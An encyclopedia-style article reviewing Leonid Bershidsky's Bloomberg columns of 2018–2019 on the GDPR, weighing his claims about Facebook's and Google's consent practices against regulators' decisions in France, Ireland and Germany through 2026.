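# Leonid Bershidsky's Bloomberg columns on the GDPR and European data protection

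## The columnist, the regulation and the columns

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. Leonid Bershidsky, a Russian journalist living in Berlin who then covered European politics and business for Bloomberg's opinion pages, wrote at least nine columns on data protection between March 2018 and February 2019. He argued that the rules were sound, that Facebook and Google only pretended to follow them, and that privacy regulators should enforce them strictly.

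Bershidsky came to the subject as a business journalist and publisher. The Kyiv Post's author page, *Leonid Bershidsky*, lists him as founding editor of Vedomosti, a Russian business daily that the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal set up together, first publisher of the Russian edition of Forbes, and founder of the opinion website Slon.ru. He also holds an MBA and worked as managing director at an investment bank. He emigrated to Germany in 2014, after protesting against Russia's annexation of Crimea. The GDPR protected him as a Berlin resident, and he starts several columns from what he found in his own account settings.

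According to his BGS Agency biography, Bershidsky was Bloomberg's Europe columnist until the 2020 pandemic and kept writing columns through 2023. The note beneath a column on software and the creative trades lists his new job on the Bloomberg News Automation Team (Bershidsky, 2023). He was still at the company in August 2026, working on the use of AI in its newsroom, according to Meduza's *Leonid Bershidsky is putting AI into Bloomberg’s newsroom* (2026). He also translates and writes fiction.

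### What the regulation requires

The GDPR governs the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, including collecting, storing, combining and sharing it. The law binds companies established in the EU. Privacy International's *Why should companies like Facebook commit to applying GDPR globally?* explained shortly before the law took effect that it also binds companies based elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union. Under Article 3, it also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people there.

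Facebook had extended this protection beyond Europe, more or less by accident. All its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so a user in Kenya could rely on Irish law and therefore EU law. On 19 April 2018, in a column that the South African technology site TechCentral reprinted, Bershidsky reported that Facebook planned to move its non-European users to its American headquarters. He took the plan as the best sign that the company's leaders were not really sorry for their handling of user data.

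Article 6 permits processing only if the person has consented or if the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, so long as the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. Fortune (2018), reporting on the first complaints under the law, described consent as one of the most frequently chosen of these six legal bases. For a company that earns its money from advertising, only consent, contract and legitimate interests are of much practical use. But people can refuse or withdraw consent, and a contract covers only what the service needs. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the user's, and if the purpose is direct marketing it must stop as soon as the user objects.

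Bershidsky tended to oversimplify the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. In *Tech is getting EU privacy rules all wrong*, published on 25 April 2018, he wrote that the rules were not complicated and mainly obliged organisations to ask people, in clear language, whether they agreed. This leaves out the other five bases. A company that can show its processing is necessary for a contract, for example, does not have to ask for consent.

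A company that does rely on consent must meet strict conditions. Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Under Article 7 the company must be able to prove that the person consented. It must also keep the request apart from other matters, put it in plain language, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Under the law's preamble, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse without detriment, and is presumed not to be free if the company asks for a single consent to operations that call for separate ones.

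Bershidsky's summary in the column of 19 April follows these conditions closely but states one more strictly than the regulation does. He wrote that a company should not make its service conditional on consent to collecting data that the service does not need. Article 7(4) requires whoever judges whether consent was free to take "utmost account" of such a condition, and the preamble presumes that consent on those terms is not free. The argument over "forced consent", the critics' name for consent obtained by making users either agree or give up the service, is partly about how far that wording permits such conditions.

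Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their products. European Data Journalism Network's *Dark patterns* distinguishes privacy by design from privacy by default. Privacy by design means that a company assesses the risks to users while it is still conceiving a service and takes measures against them. Privacy by default means that the preset options are the most protective ones, so the company collects no unnecessary data unless the user agrees. Article 25 lets a company take account of the state of the art and the cost when it chooses design measures. The rule on defaults is stricter. Unless the user takes some action, a company may process only the data that each specific purpose requires.

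In April 2018 Bershidsky thought piece-by-piece consent was perhaps the GDPR's most important demand. By January 2019, in a column The National ran as *Europe's attack on Google shifts gears to two new fronts*, he called privacy by design and by default the key demand. Under the later reading, companies would find it harder to comply just by adding another consent screen, because they would also have to change the defaults behind it.

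The regulation also gives individuals rights that they can use against a company directly. Three of them come up in the columns:

- Access (Article 15): a person can obtain a copy of the personal data that a company is processing, along with the purposes and the recipients.
- Erasure (Article 17): a person can have data deleted in several situations, one of which is that they have withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data.
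- Portability (Article 20): a person can take the data they provided, in a machine-readable format, to another service. This applies only where the company relied on consent or a contract.

Bershidsky argued that Facebook fell short on all three rights. The file that users could download left out the logs of their web browsing and included only the "ad interests" that Facebook had derived from those logs. He objected that the GDPR requires disclosure of data as the user provided it, which is closer to the portability rule. The right of access supports his complaint better because it covers personal data from any source. On erasure, he could not work out how an ordinary user could delete their data through Facebook's interface. On portability, he pointed out that Facebook let people download their contacts only as text, so they could not really move their online friendships to a competitor.

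Article 83 sets two tiers of fines. The higher tier covers breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal bases and consent, and individuals' rights, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower tier covers breaches of a company's organisational duties, with a maximum of €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. Bershidsky wrote that companies risked the 4% fine both for lacking sufficient consent and for ignoring privacy by design, and put Facebook's exposure at $1.6 billion on its 2017 revenue. That figure is right for consent, but privacy by design falls under Article 25, which is in the lower tier. A design failure would therefore have exposed Facebook to about half as much, unless the regulator also found a breach of the basic principles.

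Each member state has its own data protection authority, such as France's CNIL or Ireland's Data Protection Commission. To spare companies parallel proceedings in every country, the GDPR assigns cross-border cases to a lead authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. A company that operates in several states then generally answers only to that authority, according to *GDPR financial penalties* (2019), a post on the lawyers' blog Panopticon. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, and a board of all the national regulators settles disputes they cannot resolve among themselves.

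Facebook and Google both had their European headquarters in Dublin, which suggested that the Irish commission would be the lead regulator for both. But according to Inside Privacy's *Google Fined €50 Million in France for GDPR Violation*, the French regulator, the CNIL, found in January 2019 that Google had no main establishment in the EU, because its Irish company lacked the power to decide how Google processed the data in question. The CNIL could therefore act on its own.

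### March 2018

Bershidsky's run of columns began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In mid-March 2018 newspapers reported that the British political consultancy had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users from a Cambridge academic, who had gathered it through an app. Most of the outrage fell on the consultancy. On 21 March the Bangkok Post carried Bershidsky's column *The Cambridge Analytica Red Herring* (2018).

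A few days later, in a column of 26 March that TechCentral ran as *Only a tech revolution will restore privacy*, Bershidsky described Cambridge Analytica as only one data broker among many, a company that bought information and repackaged it for election campaigns. He was responding to a series of tweets by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, who had urged users to care about their data and to press companies and governments to do the same. Bershidsky sympathised but thought that users could do little.

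His reasons were practical. A determined person can switch off ad targeting on Facebook and Twitter and delete past activity from a Google account. But they cannot easily stop sites with programmatic advertising from passing their browsing and search history to software that bids, on behalf of advertisers, to show them an ad. They also cannot easily purge the dossiers that data brokers hold, and most mobile apps collect and share data too. He therefore saw the problem as a business model that extended well beyond Facebook. Google, Twitter and traditional publishers also gave things away, played down the data collection to users, and sold advertisers on the promise of more precise targeting.

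Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had defended that model in an interview with the New York Times, arguing that many people could not afford to pay much, so a service for everyone had to be free and funded by advertising. Bershidsky replied that advertising does not have to depend on personal data. His example was the messaging service Telegram, which had about 170 million users and had raised $850 million in a sale of digital coins, with another $850 million on the way. Telegram planned an economy inside the app, with its own cryptocurrency, and would fund itself by taking a percentage of the transactions. Owners of public channels would sell advertising based on what their audience had come to read, as magazines do, so nobody would need profiles of individual readers.

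Bershidsky hoped that such models would displace the old one in social media, but admitted that the hope might be rash and that Telegram's planned economy did not exist yet. It never opened as planned, because Telegram abandoned the project in May 2020 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission took it to court. This removed his only worked example, although a failure over securities law is little evidence of whether advertising without profiles can be profitable.

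He expected no such revolution for search engines and the strongest publishers, so he turned to pressure and regulation. He proposed that users who did not want to give up data or see ads could pay a subscription, as they do on Spotify. The others would in effect sell their data for a percentage of the advertising revenue they generated. If platforms refused to offer these choices, regulators could force them to.

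The second option would have brought most people very little money. Bershidsky's April column gives Facebook a reported 2.1 billion users and includes figures that imply revenue of about $40 billion in 2017. That is roughly $19 per user, and each user would have received only a share of it. The subscription does not address Zuckerberg's point about people who cannot pay. It is also hard to reconcile with the conditions for consent that Bershidsky set out in April, since a person who must pay to refuse may not be refusing "without detriment". He did not discuss this conflict in either column.

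Bershidsky's column of 26 March does not mention the GDPR, although the law was two months from taking effect. He treats regulation as a second-best remedy and says he envies Berners-Lee's optimism about it. Within four weeks he was assessing Facebook against the GDPR point by point.

### The columns from April 2018 to February 2019

Seven more columns cover the law from the weeks before it took effect to the first large fine. The last two respond closely to events. The CNIL fined Google on 21 January 2019, according to *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (EDPB, 2019), a notice from the board of national regulators. Germany's competition authority ruled against Facebook on 7 February, Busvine reported for Reuters in *Facebook's data gathering hit by German anti-trust clampdown* (2019).

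Newspapers and websites reprinted the columns under different, sometimes misleading headlines. The column on venture funding circulated as Bloomberg Opinion's *Facebook and Google Aren’t Hurt by GDPR, but Smaller Firms Are*, although Bershidsky argued in it that the law appeared to have hurt Facebook and Google too. The January column also ran in the Salt Lake Tribune as *Europe’s next two fronts in its war on Google* (2019).

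- 19 April 2018, TechCentral, *Why Facebook fears Europe’s new privacy rules*: Facebook's settings and data policy fail the conditions for consent.
- 25 April 2018, Bershidsky in the Salt Lake Tribune, *Tech is getting EU privacy rules all wrong*: companies send users thousands of words of legal text where a three-column table would do.
- 30 May 2018, TechCentral, *Big tech shows contempt for new privacy rules*: the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems and his non-profit noyb are right to complain that users had no free choice.
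- 29 June 2018, TechCentral, *How Facebook and Google dodge tough new data rules*: a Norwegian report documents the "dark patterns", or manipulative interfaces, with which both companies steer users away from privacy.
- November 2018, Bloomberg Opinion, on venture funding: a fall in investment in European technology firms does not show that the GDPR has failed.
- January 2019, The National, *Europe’s attack on Google shifts gears to two new fronts*: the French fine is small, but Google will have to change its behaviour in the long term.
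- February 2019, Bloomberg Opinion's *Germany Gets It Wrong on Facebook*: the objection to Facebook's data collection is fair, but it is a matter for privacy regulators and not for the competition authority.

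## Whether Facebook and Google really asked for consent

Bershidsky's main accusation was that Facebook and Google took people's data without ever really asking for their consent. He made it in four columns between 19 April and 29 June 2018, drawing first on his own account settings and then on evidence that campaigners and researchers had gathered.

### Facebook's settings in April 2018

In the column that TechCentral reprinted on 19 April, Bershidsky looked for places where Facebook met the GDPR's conditions for consent. The "Privacy Settings and Tools" section of his profile did not ask him to agree to any kind of data collection. The data policy had no links to consent forms for particular types of data. He found some controls under "Ads", where he thought most people would not look, but even there Facebook did not ask him directly whether he agreed.

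His example was an advertising category Facebook had put him in, "Returned from travels 1 week ago". The label was correct, but he had posted nothing about his recent trips and had never explicitly agreed to share that information with advertisers. He could delete the label but could not stop Facebook from collecting the data behind it. Facebook probably inferred the trip from his location. According to its data policy, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) later quoted in its decision on Facebook, the company worked out location from IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, from check-ins and, with permission, from the phone itself. Logging in from a hotel could be enough to reveal a trip.

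Facebook had just promised to ask users whether it could "use data from partners" to target advertising. Bershidsky found this wording evasive and drafted a plainer version. In his version, Facebook would tell users that for years it had collected data on their browsing and app use outside Facebook, and that it used the data to sort them into categories for advertisers. It would then ask, "May we continue or would you like us to stop?" He suspected that Facebook avoided such a question because only the most carefree users would say yes.

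He ran this check five weeks before the GDPR applied, on settings that Facebook was about to change. Consent was still a fair test then. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, Facebook had been relying on its users' consent, including for behavioural advertising (ads chosen from a record of what a person does). With its new terms of service, it switched to contract as the legal basis for most of its processing. This weakened Bershidsky's argument, because a missing consent form is a breach only if the company needs consent.

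### The three-column table

By 25 April, companies were emailing people their new privacy policies, and Bershidsky complained that they were written for lawyers. Twitter's policy was more than 8,800 words long, not counting its separate terms of service and rules. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, scattered links to its settings pages through the text, so a reader who followed one might never find the way back. Facebook had a big blue button for agreeing but only a text link for deleting the account, although deletion is the bigger decision.

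The best policy Bershidsky had seen came from the Kiln Theatre in London. It too was long, but it had a table that matched each purpose with the types of data used for it. He wanted every company to provide such a table with a third column, where the user would tick "I agree" or "I object" for each type of data. If a company considered consent obligatory, ticking "I object" would open a pop-up explaining why, with a link to the local regulator's complaint form.

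The table below applies his design to Facebook, using purposes and data types from the company's 2018 terms and data policy. The last column shows what Facebook offered in May 2018, according to the Irish commission and *Deceived by Design* (2018), the Norwegian Consumer Council study that Bershidsky's June column was based on.

| Purpose | Types of data | Consent | What Facebook offered |
|---|---|---|---|
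| To publish posts and deliver messages | Posts; photos; messages | "I object" opens the pop-up | Accept the terms or delete the account |
| To detect misuse | Account details; activity | "I object" opens the pop-up | Accept the terms or delete the account |
| To suggest groups, events and friends | Connections; pages followed; activity on Instagram and Messenger | I agree / I object | Accept the terms or delete the account |
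| To personalise ads with Facebook's own data | Interests; actions; connections; location | I agree / I object | Accept the terms or delete the account, with some choices in the ad settings |
| To personalise ads with partners' data | Browsing and app use outside Facebook | I agree / I object | A separate setting, on by default |
| To measure ads for advertisers | Websites visited; ads seen | I agree / I object | Accept the terms or delete the account |
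| To recognise people in photos | Face-recognition template | I agree / I object | A separate setting, on for users who clicked straight through |

Facebook's pop-up offered a separate choice on two of the seven purposes. But the design is flawed in the first two rows, where an "I object" box that leads only to an explanation gives the user no choice. Consent that nobody can refuse is not valid under the GDPR. Requiring consent for detecting misuse would also make no sense, because people who run fake accounts would object. The law has other legal bases for such cases. A better third column would name the legal basis for each purpose and offer boxes only where that basis is consent.

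Bershidsky also let the company decide which rows were obligatory. Facebook could have made personalised advertising obligatory, and in effect it did. Even this shortened table would need more than a dozen pairs of boxes if every type of data had its own pair. In June Bershidsky approvingly quoted the Norwegian researchers' complaint that Google gave users "an overwhelming amount of granular choices to micromanage", but he did not consider whether his own table might do the same.

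### noyb's complaints

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, Max Schrems's organisation noyb filed four complaints over forced consent, each on behalf of one user. It complained about Google's Android to the French regulator, Instagram to the Belgian, WhatsApp to the one in Hamburg and Facebook to the Austrian. In a statement that day, noyb argued that Article 7(4) prohibits any bundling of a service with consent. On this reading, a company could still use the data strictly necessary for the service, but would need the user to opt in freely before using it for advertising. Like Bershidsky's summary of 19 April, this reading goes further than the text of Article 7(4).

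The Data Protection Commission noted that nobody disputed the essential facts behind the Facebook complaint. Facebook led existing users through a series of screens, the last of which asked them to accept the new terms. Users who looked for an alternative learned that they could not keep using Facebook without accepting, but could download a copy of their data and delete their account. The complainant called this forced consent and said that Facebook had listed all six legal bases in its policy without explaining which one it used for what. Schrems told the press that the procedure reminded him of "a North Korean election process", Fortune reported.

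In the 30 May column, which TechCentral also carried, Bershidsky sided with Schrems because he could not find a way to reject some of Facebook's new rules and concluded that he had not freely given his consent. The Android complaint was similar. Users could not activate a new phone without accepting all of Google's terms, so noyb argued that their consent was not "specific" either.

The complaint, as Bershidsky retold it, somewhat overstated the case in saying that Facebook demanded consent to its entire privacy policy. Facebook denied that the data policy was part of the terms. It also let users decide separately about several uses of their data, including face recognition, and people who refused those uses could keep their accounts. The Norwegian study is about how Facebook presented those choices.

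### The Norwegian study

The government-funded Norwegian Consumer Council tested the privacy pop-ups that Facebook, Google and Microsoft's Windows 10 showed users in the spring of 2018. Its researchers set up dummy accounts, compared the results with their own accounts, and drew a flowchart of every route through the screens. Bershidsky's 29 June column, again in TechCentral, follows the study closely, but some of his figures are wrong.

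| Service | Clicks to accept | Clicks to limit data use | Bershidsky's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4 in the text, 5 in the flowchart | 13 | 1 against 13 |
| Google | 2 | 9 | "similar" to Facebook |
| Windows 10 | 7 | 7 | "about the same number" either way |

Bershidsky wrote that opting in to Facebook's data collection took "a single click". But users had to press the blue button on several screens in a row, so refusing took about three times as many clicks as accepting, not thirteen times as many.

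His second error was in Facebook's favour. He described the 13 clicks as the way to opt out of authorising data collection, but according to the Norwegian Consumer Council, they only switched off face recognition and the use of some partner data for choosing ads. Facebook went on collecting the partner data, and it could still personalise ads with what people did on its own services. Bershidsky's plainer wording of 19 April would have addressed this, since he wanted Facebook to ask whether it could go on collecting the data at all.

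He also wrote that deleting data already collected, such as location history, took 30 to 40 pages "in both cases". The researchers tried this only with Google. Two testers followed between 30 and 40 links looking for a way to delete their whole location history, gave up, and found the answer through a web search. Of five more people who then tried, one found the right option easily, two found it after some wandering, one got lost, and one gave up after more than twenty clicks. The dashboard was confusing, but finding the option did not normally take 30 to 40 pages.

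Bershidsky is fair to Microsoft. Windows 10 had no preselected answers, and refusing took no longer than accepting. He also reported that Microsoft described sharing data in glowing terms. He left out the council's further criticisms that one setting used a shining light bulb for "yes" and a dimmed one for "no", and that users had to answer before they could use the computer. He acknowledged that Microsoft could be more even-handed because Windows depends less on user data.

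The clearest problem in the study is face recognition. A face template is biometric data, for which the GDPR requires explicit consent, so Facebook could not rely on its contract with the user. Although the heading on the screen invited people to turn the feature on if they wanted it, anyone who pressed "Accept and continue" turned it on, and keeping it off took four more clicks. Facebook also warned that without the feature it could not act if a stranger used the person's photo to impersonate them, but did not list everything else it might do with the data.

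The council was more careful than Bershidsky about legality. It called the designs unethical and questioned whether consent obtained this way was valid, but said that a full legal analysis was outside its scope. It also did not measure how many users would have chosen differently on neutral screens. Bershidsky concluded that the companies only pretended to follow the rules. The study supports him on the design of the screens but does not establish whether the companies broke the law.

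### Advertising as part of the contract

Facebook's best reply was that it had not asked for consent to most of its processing because it did not need to. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR, which does not rank them. A person who clicks "I accept" enters into a contract, and Facebook's terms described a personalised service, with ads meant to be as relevant as everything else on the page. The company had to process personal data to deliver that service. On this view, the rules on freely given consent did not apply, and Facebook could turn away people who rejected its terms, as any business does.

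This was a serious argument, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission accepted it. The Commission considered a personalised service, including personalised advertising, central to the bargain between Facebook and its users. Google's public response to noyb was much more general. In a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook & Google first co's to face complaints of GDPR noncompliance* (2018), Google said only that it built privacy and security into its products from the start and was committed to complying with the GDPR.

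Bershidsky anticipated the contract argument on 30 May, when he wrote that most users, especially those who joined before Facebook carried ads, would be surprised to learn that personalised ads were an inalienable part of the deal. The Norwegian researchers similarly described Facebook's core function as a social network and said that targeted advertising was not directly part of what it did for users. People surely knew that Facebook showed ads, but that does not mean they had asked for ads chosen from a profile of their behaviour.

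Still, the argument counts against his statement of 25 April that the GDPR's rules "aren't complicated". They are fairly simple for a company that relies on consent, which has to ask clearly and accept a refusal. Deciding whether it needs consent at all is harder. When the Irish commission circulated its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram, ten of the 47 other authorities objected, mainly because they did not think personalised advertising was necessary for the contract. The Irish commission would not give way, so the question went to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national regulators. The answer came four and a half years after noyb's complaints.

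But the difficulty of the law does not excuse the documents that Bershidsky complained about. All the authorities agreed that Facebook had failed to tell users clearly what it did with their data, for what purpose and on which legal basis. A table with the legal bases filled in would have supplied much of this information.

### The Irish decisions

The board ruled on 5 December 2022 that Facebook's parent company, Meta, could not rely on contract for behavioural advertising, because this was not a core element of its services. Meta had therefore processed the data unlawfully. The board also found that Meta had presented its services misleadingly, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023).

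The Irish commission adopted its final decisions on 31 December 2022. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave the company three months to comply. Its drafts had proposed fines of at most €36 million and €23 million. Meta strongly disagreed and said it would appeal in the Irish courts, according to Irish Legal News' *Facebook and Instagram fined €390m over GDPR breaches*.

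noyb won these cases on a different ground from the one in its headline. The Irish commission rejected the claim of forced consent, reasoning that Meta had not relied on consent and so could not have forced it. It went on to conclude that Meta did not have to rely on consent, but here the EDPB stopped it. Nobody had examined whether Meta processed sensitive data, such as information about health or political views, and the board ordered a new investigation. The commission considered this order an overreach and challenged it before the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in January 2025.

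The WhatsApp decision of 12 January 2023 was a smaller victory. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the dispute was about improving the service and keeping it secure, not advertising. The board again ruled out contract as the legal basis, except for IT security, and the Irish commission fined WhatsApp €5.5 million. It had fined WhatsApp €225 million in an earlier case over its lack of transparency. No other authority objected to the commission's finding that WhatsApp did not need consent for these purposes.

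In his 30 May column, Bershidsky imagined that a court might one day find that users had not freely consented, and wrote, "Fines will be paid, and new consent forms will be pushed to us." He was right about the fines, the forms and the years it would take. However, regulators faulted Facebook for having no valid legal basis for its behavioural advertising, which is arguably worse, rather than for obtaining consent improperly. He was also right about consent in Google's case, since the French regulator found in January 2019 that the company had no valid consent for personalised ads.

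### Pay or consent

Before turning to consent, Meta changed the legal basis for its behavioural advertising from contract to legitimate interests, as the lawyer Megan Whitaker described, and Norway's regulator pressed the Irish regulator to ban this temporarily. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta in July 2023, the company let users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe choose, from November 2023, between consenting to personalised ads and paying for a version without ads, at first from €9.99 a month.

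This was close to the subscription Bershidsky had proposed in March 2018. Meta could also cite the court's ruling, which had allowed for an alternative service "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But in April 2024 the European Data Protection Board gave its opinion that large platforms offering only these two choices would usually not obtain valid consent.

The European Commission challenged the offer under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which binds the largest platforms and uses the GDPR's definition of consent. Under the DMA, a platform must offer a less personalised but equivalent version to users who refuse to let it combine their data from different services. In July 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta offered no such version. According to Fortune (2024), Meta replied that its subscription followed the direction of Europe's highest court.

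In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, the decision covers the period from March 2024, when the DMA's obligations became binding, to November 2024. That November Meta added a free option with less personalised ads. Meta (2026) has appealed against the fine and maintains in its yearly compliance report that this option goes far beyond what the law requires.

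The new option was hard to find. After choosing between paying and seeing ads, users saw a screen telling them that they were "all set", although they had yet to choose between more and less personalised ads. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by the European consumer organisation, considers it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that second choice. In June 2025, RTÉ reported, the European Commission warned Meta of possible daily fines. In December Meta promised to present the choice differently. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) welcomed this as the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's networks and said the Commission would gather evidence on how many people used it.

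Meta began to introduce the new screens in January 2026 and planned to make them impossible to dismiss from March. The paid version remains, but users who choose ads must now pick between fully and less personalised ones. BEUC acknowledges that the "all set" screen has gone. Its other objections closely resemble those in Bershidsky's 2018 columns. The less personalised option still appears only at the second step, the personalised one is likely to be preselected, and people who refuse it have to sit through ad breaks. Meta warns them that their ads "will be less related" to their interests, much as Google warned in 2018 that ads would be "less useful". Users can choose between two packages of data use, but they still cannot accept or reject each type of data as in Bershidsky's table.

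In March 2026 BEUC urged the Commission to impose periodic penalties on Meta and urged the data protection authorities to finish their own investigations into the company. In the summer of 2026, noyb's case list showed the May 2018 complaint against Google as partly decided. It still listed the complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as pending, along with two that noyb had filed against Meta in the months after the subscription began.

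## Who should enforce the rules, and how hard

In early 2019, actions against Google and Facebook led Bershidsky to say which kind of authority should enforce the rules. He called the €50 million fine that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, imposed on Google on 21 January an important salvo, although Bloomberg's editorial board opposed it. Germany's competition authority announced on 7 February that it had restricted Facebook's use of data, and he thought it should have stayed out of the matter.

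### The French fine on Google

The CNIL acted on complaints from noyb and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that represented 10,000 people. CNIL staff went through the steps of creating a Google account on a new Android phone. They found two breaches, according to the notice the EDPB republished.

The first was a lack of clear information. Google had spread its explanations of why it processed data, what types it processed and how long it stored them over several documents, so users sometimes needed five or six actions to find them. The second was invalid consent to personalised ads. The ad setting was behind a "More options" button, with the box already ticked, and users had to agree to all of Google's processing at once to create the account.

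Bershidsky's column in The National summarised the CNIL's finding on consent correctly but linked it to privacy by design and by default, which is covered by Article 25. The CNIL did not rely on that article. It found breaches of Articles 6, 12 and 13, which cover legal bases and information. A pre-ticked box is a bad default, but it mattered in this case because it made the consent invalid.

Bershidsky called the CNIL's €50 million ($57 million) fine against Google a "rounding error" next to the $11 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, earned each quarter in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The fine came to roughly half a day's revenue from the region. noyb's *€50 million fine for Google confirmed by French Court* (2020) put the maximum at €3.7 billion, about 74 times as much. The European Commission had fined Google €4.3 billion in a competition case the year before the CNIL's fine.

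Bershidsky's comparison makes the fine look somewhat smaller than it was, because the CNIL was dealing only with users in France, while the $11 billion came from three regions. The fine would probably equal days of Google's French revenue rather than hours. Still, the GDPR's ceiling depends on worldwide turnover, so the CNIL did not have to limit itself to a sum that was modest for France.

He was unsure whether other regulators would follow. Taking on Google required courage, he wrote, because the company could afford heavy lobbying and the longest trials, and the head of the CNIL was about to leave her post. But he expected the cases to keep coming because Europe had plenty of committed privacy campaigners. He compared the attacks to mosquito bites on an elephant and doubted that Google could avoid changing its behaviour in the long term. According to Debevoise's *GDPR Means Business* (2019),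 a law firm's note on the fine, the same two groups had already filed similar complaints with the CNIL against Apple, Facebook, Amazon and LinkedIn.

### Google's appeal and its move to Ireland

Google appealed to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat. It argued that the Irish regulator should have handled the case, that users could agree to several purposes with one click if a link led to the details, and that the fine was disproportionate.

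The Council of State (2020) rejected Google's appeal on 19 June 2020. It agreed with the CNIL about the limited role of Google's Irish company, and noted that the Irish regulator had publicly said in August 2018 that it was not Google's lead authority. On consent, the judges held that people who accept everything at once without adequate information beforehand have not given informed consent. They also noted that the link to Google's storage periods was on page 68 of its privacy document. They found the €50 million fine proportionate to the seriousness and length of the breaches and to Google's finances. It was still the highest fine under the GDPR at that point, according to Gibson Dunn's *French Administrative Supreme Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine Against Google LLC* (2020).

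The French victory on jurisdiction was of little use in later cases because on 22 January 2019, the day after the fine, Google gave its Irish company new responsibilities for data processing in Europe. Bershidsky saw the danger at once, reporting that the move put Google's whole European operation under the Irish regulator, which La Quadrature du Net described as "understaffed and drowning in complaints".

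Although the Irish regulator now took the lead on new cross-border GDPR complaints against Google, the CNIL could still act on cookies, because separate EU rules cover them and do not assign cases to a lead authority. In March 2020 it found that Google's site placed seven cookies on a visitor's computer on arrival, four of them purely for advertising. The Conseil d'Etat upheld the resulting €100 million in fines. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million over advertisements in Gmail and cookies placed when people created accounts. Bershidsky was therefore right that the French case would not be the last.

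### Germany's order against Facebook

The Federal Cartel Office, or Bundeskartellamt, had investigated Facebook for about three years. People could use the network only if they let Facebook collect data about them from WhatsApp, Instagram, and other companies' websites and apps that used Facebook's tools, and attach it to their accounts. When it announced its decision, the Bundeskartellamt (2019) explained that a page with a "Like" button sent data to Facebook as soon as it loaded, even if the visitor did not click the button.

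The office ordered Facebook to stop combining such data without voluntary consent and to keep serving people who refused. The order covered private users in Germany and gave the company twelve months to comply. It did not restrict what Facebook did with data from its own website and app.

In his February column for Bloomberg Opinion, Bershidsky called the order fair in principle but thought the wrong regulator had issued it. He argued that taking data without permission is a privacy violation, not an antitrust one. He wanted national data protection authorities to bring the cases and European courts to review them, which would build a body of practice on applying the GDPR. In his view, the Cartel Office should have dropped its investigation when the regulation took effect.

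Facebook made a similar argument. It wanted the Irish commission to oversee its compliance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *German competition regulator restricts Facebook data use*. Leaving Facebook to the privacy regulators meant leaving it mainly to the Irish one, and only weeks earlier Bershidsky had passed on a warning that this regulator could not cope. His February column is weaker for not mentioning this problem.

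He also objected to how the Cartel Office had defined the market. People use many services to keep in touch, so he thought a monopoly case should look at advertising shares instead of user numbers, which would make Google the more obvious target. He cited the head of Cliqz, a German developer of privacy software, who said Facebook monitored one in four website visits while Alphabet tracked 80% of all page loads. An order against Facebook alone would merely weaken it against its larger rival.

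### The Cartel Office's case

The Cartel Office's best argument was that users who disliked Facebook's terms lacked the alternatives a competitive market would offer. Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users of social networks in Germany. Because a social network is only useful if one's friends are on it, a competitor would have to attract many people before it was worth joining. Users therefore had to let Facebook combine their data or do without the network, and the office did not regard acceptance on those terms as voluntary.

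German courts already treated unfair contract terms as a possible abuse of a dominant position, just as they did excessive prices. Germany's Cartel Office applied this principle to Facebook's data terms and used the GDPR as its standard of fairness. In a background paper, the office added that the extra data collected under these terms made Facebook's network harder to leave and its advertising harder to compete with (Bundeskartellamt, 2019). It argued that a competition authority had to monitor this kind of dominance because data protection officers could not.

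This is a good answer to Bershidsky's point about advertising. A company's share of the advertising market shows its power over advertisers, but the Cartel Office was mainly concerned with Facebook's power over its users. Google's wider tracking did not give those users an alternative to Facebook. Bershidsky's worry about fairness between the two companies was more reasonable. The office later turned to Google, and in October 2023 it obtained commitments that gave users more choice over how Google combined their data.

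Bershidsky also made the office look weaker than it was. He reported that it had not fined Facebook but could impose periodic fines of up to €10 million if the company failed to comply. It could also have imposed an ordinary fine of up to 10% of annual turnover, compared with the GDPR's 4%. It chose not to because in such complex cases it aimed to change future behaviour.

### What the courts decided

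At first the courts shared Bershidsky's doubts about the case. In August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order. The judges reasoned that if users did not know what they were agreeing to, it was probably because they could not be bothered to read the terms, and that Facebook's market power had nothing to do with it.

The Federal Court of Justice reversed this in June 2020, but for a different reason from the Cartel Office's. It objected that users could not opt out of the intensive personalisation. Whether Facebook had breached the GDPR was not decisive, as Data Protection Report (2020) explained. With effective competition, Facebook would probably have had to offer a version that used less data. The judges kept competition law and privacy law apart, as Bershidsky had wanted, and still found an abuse of dominance.

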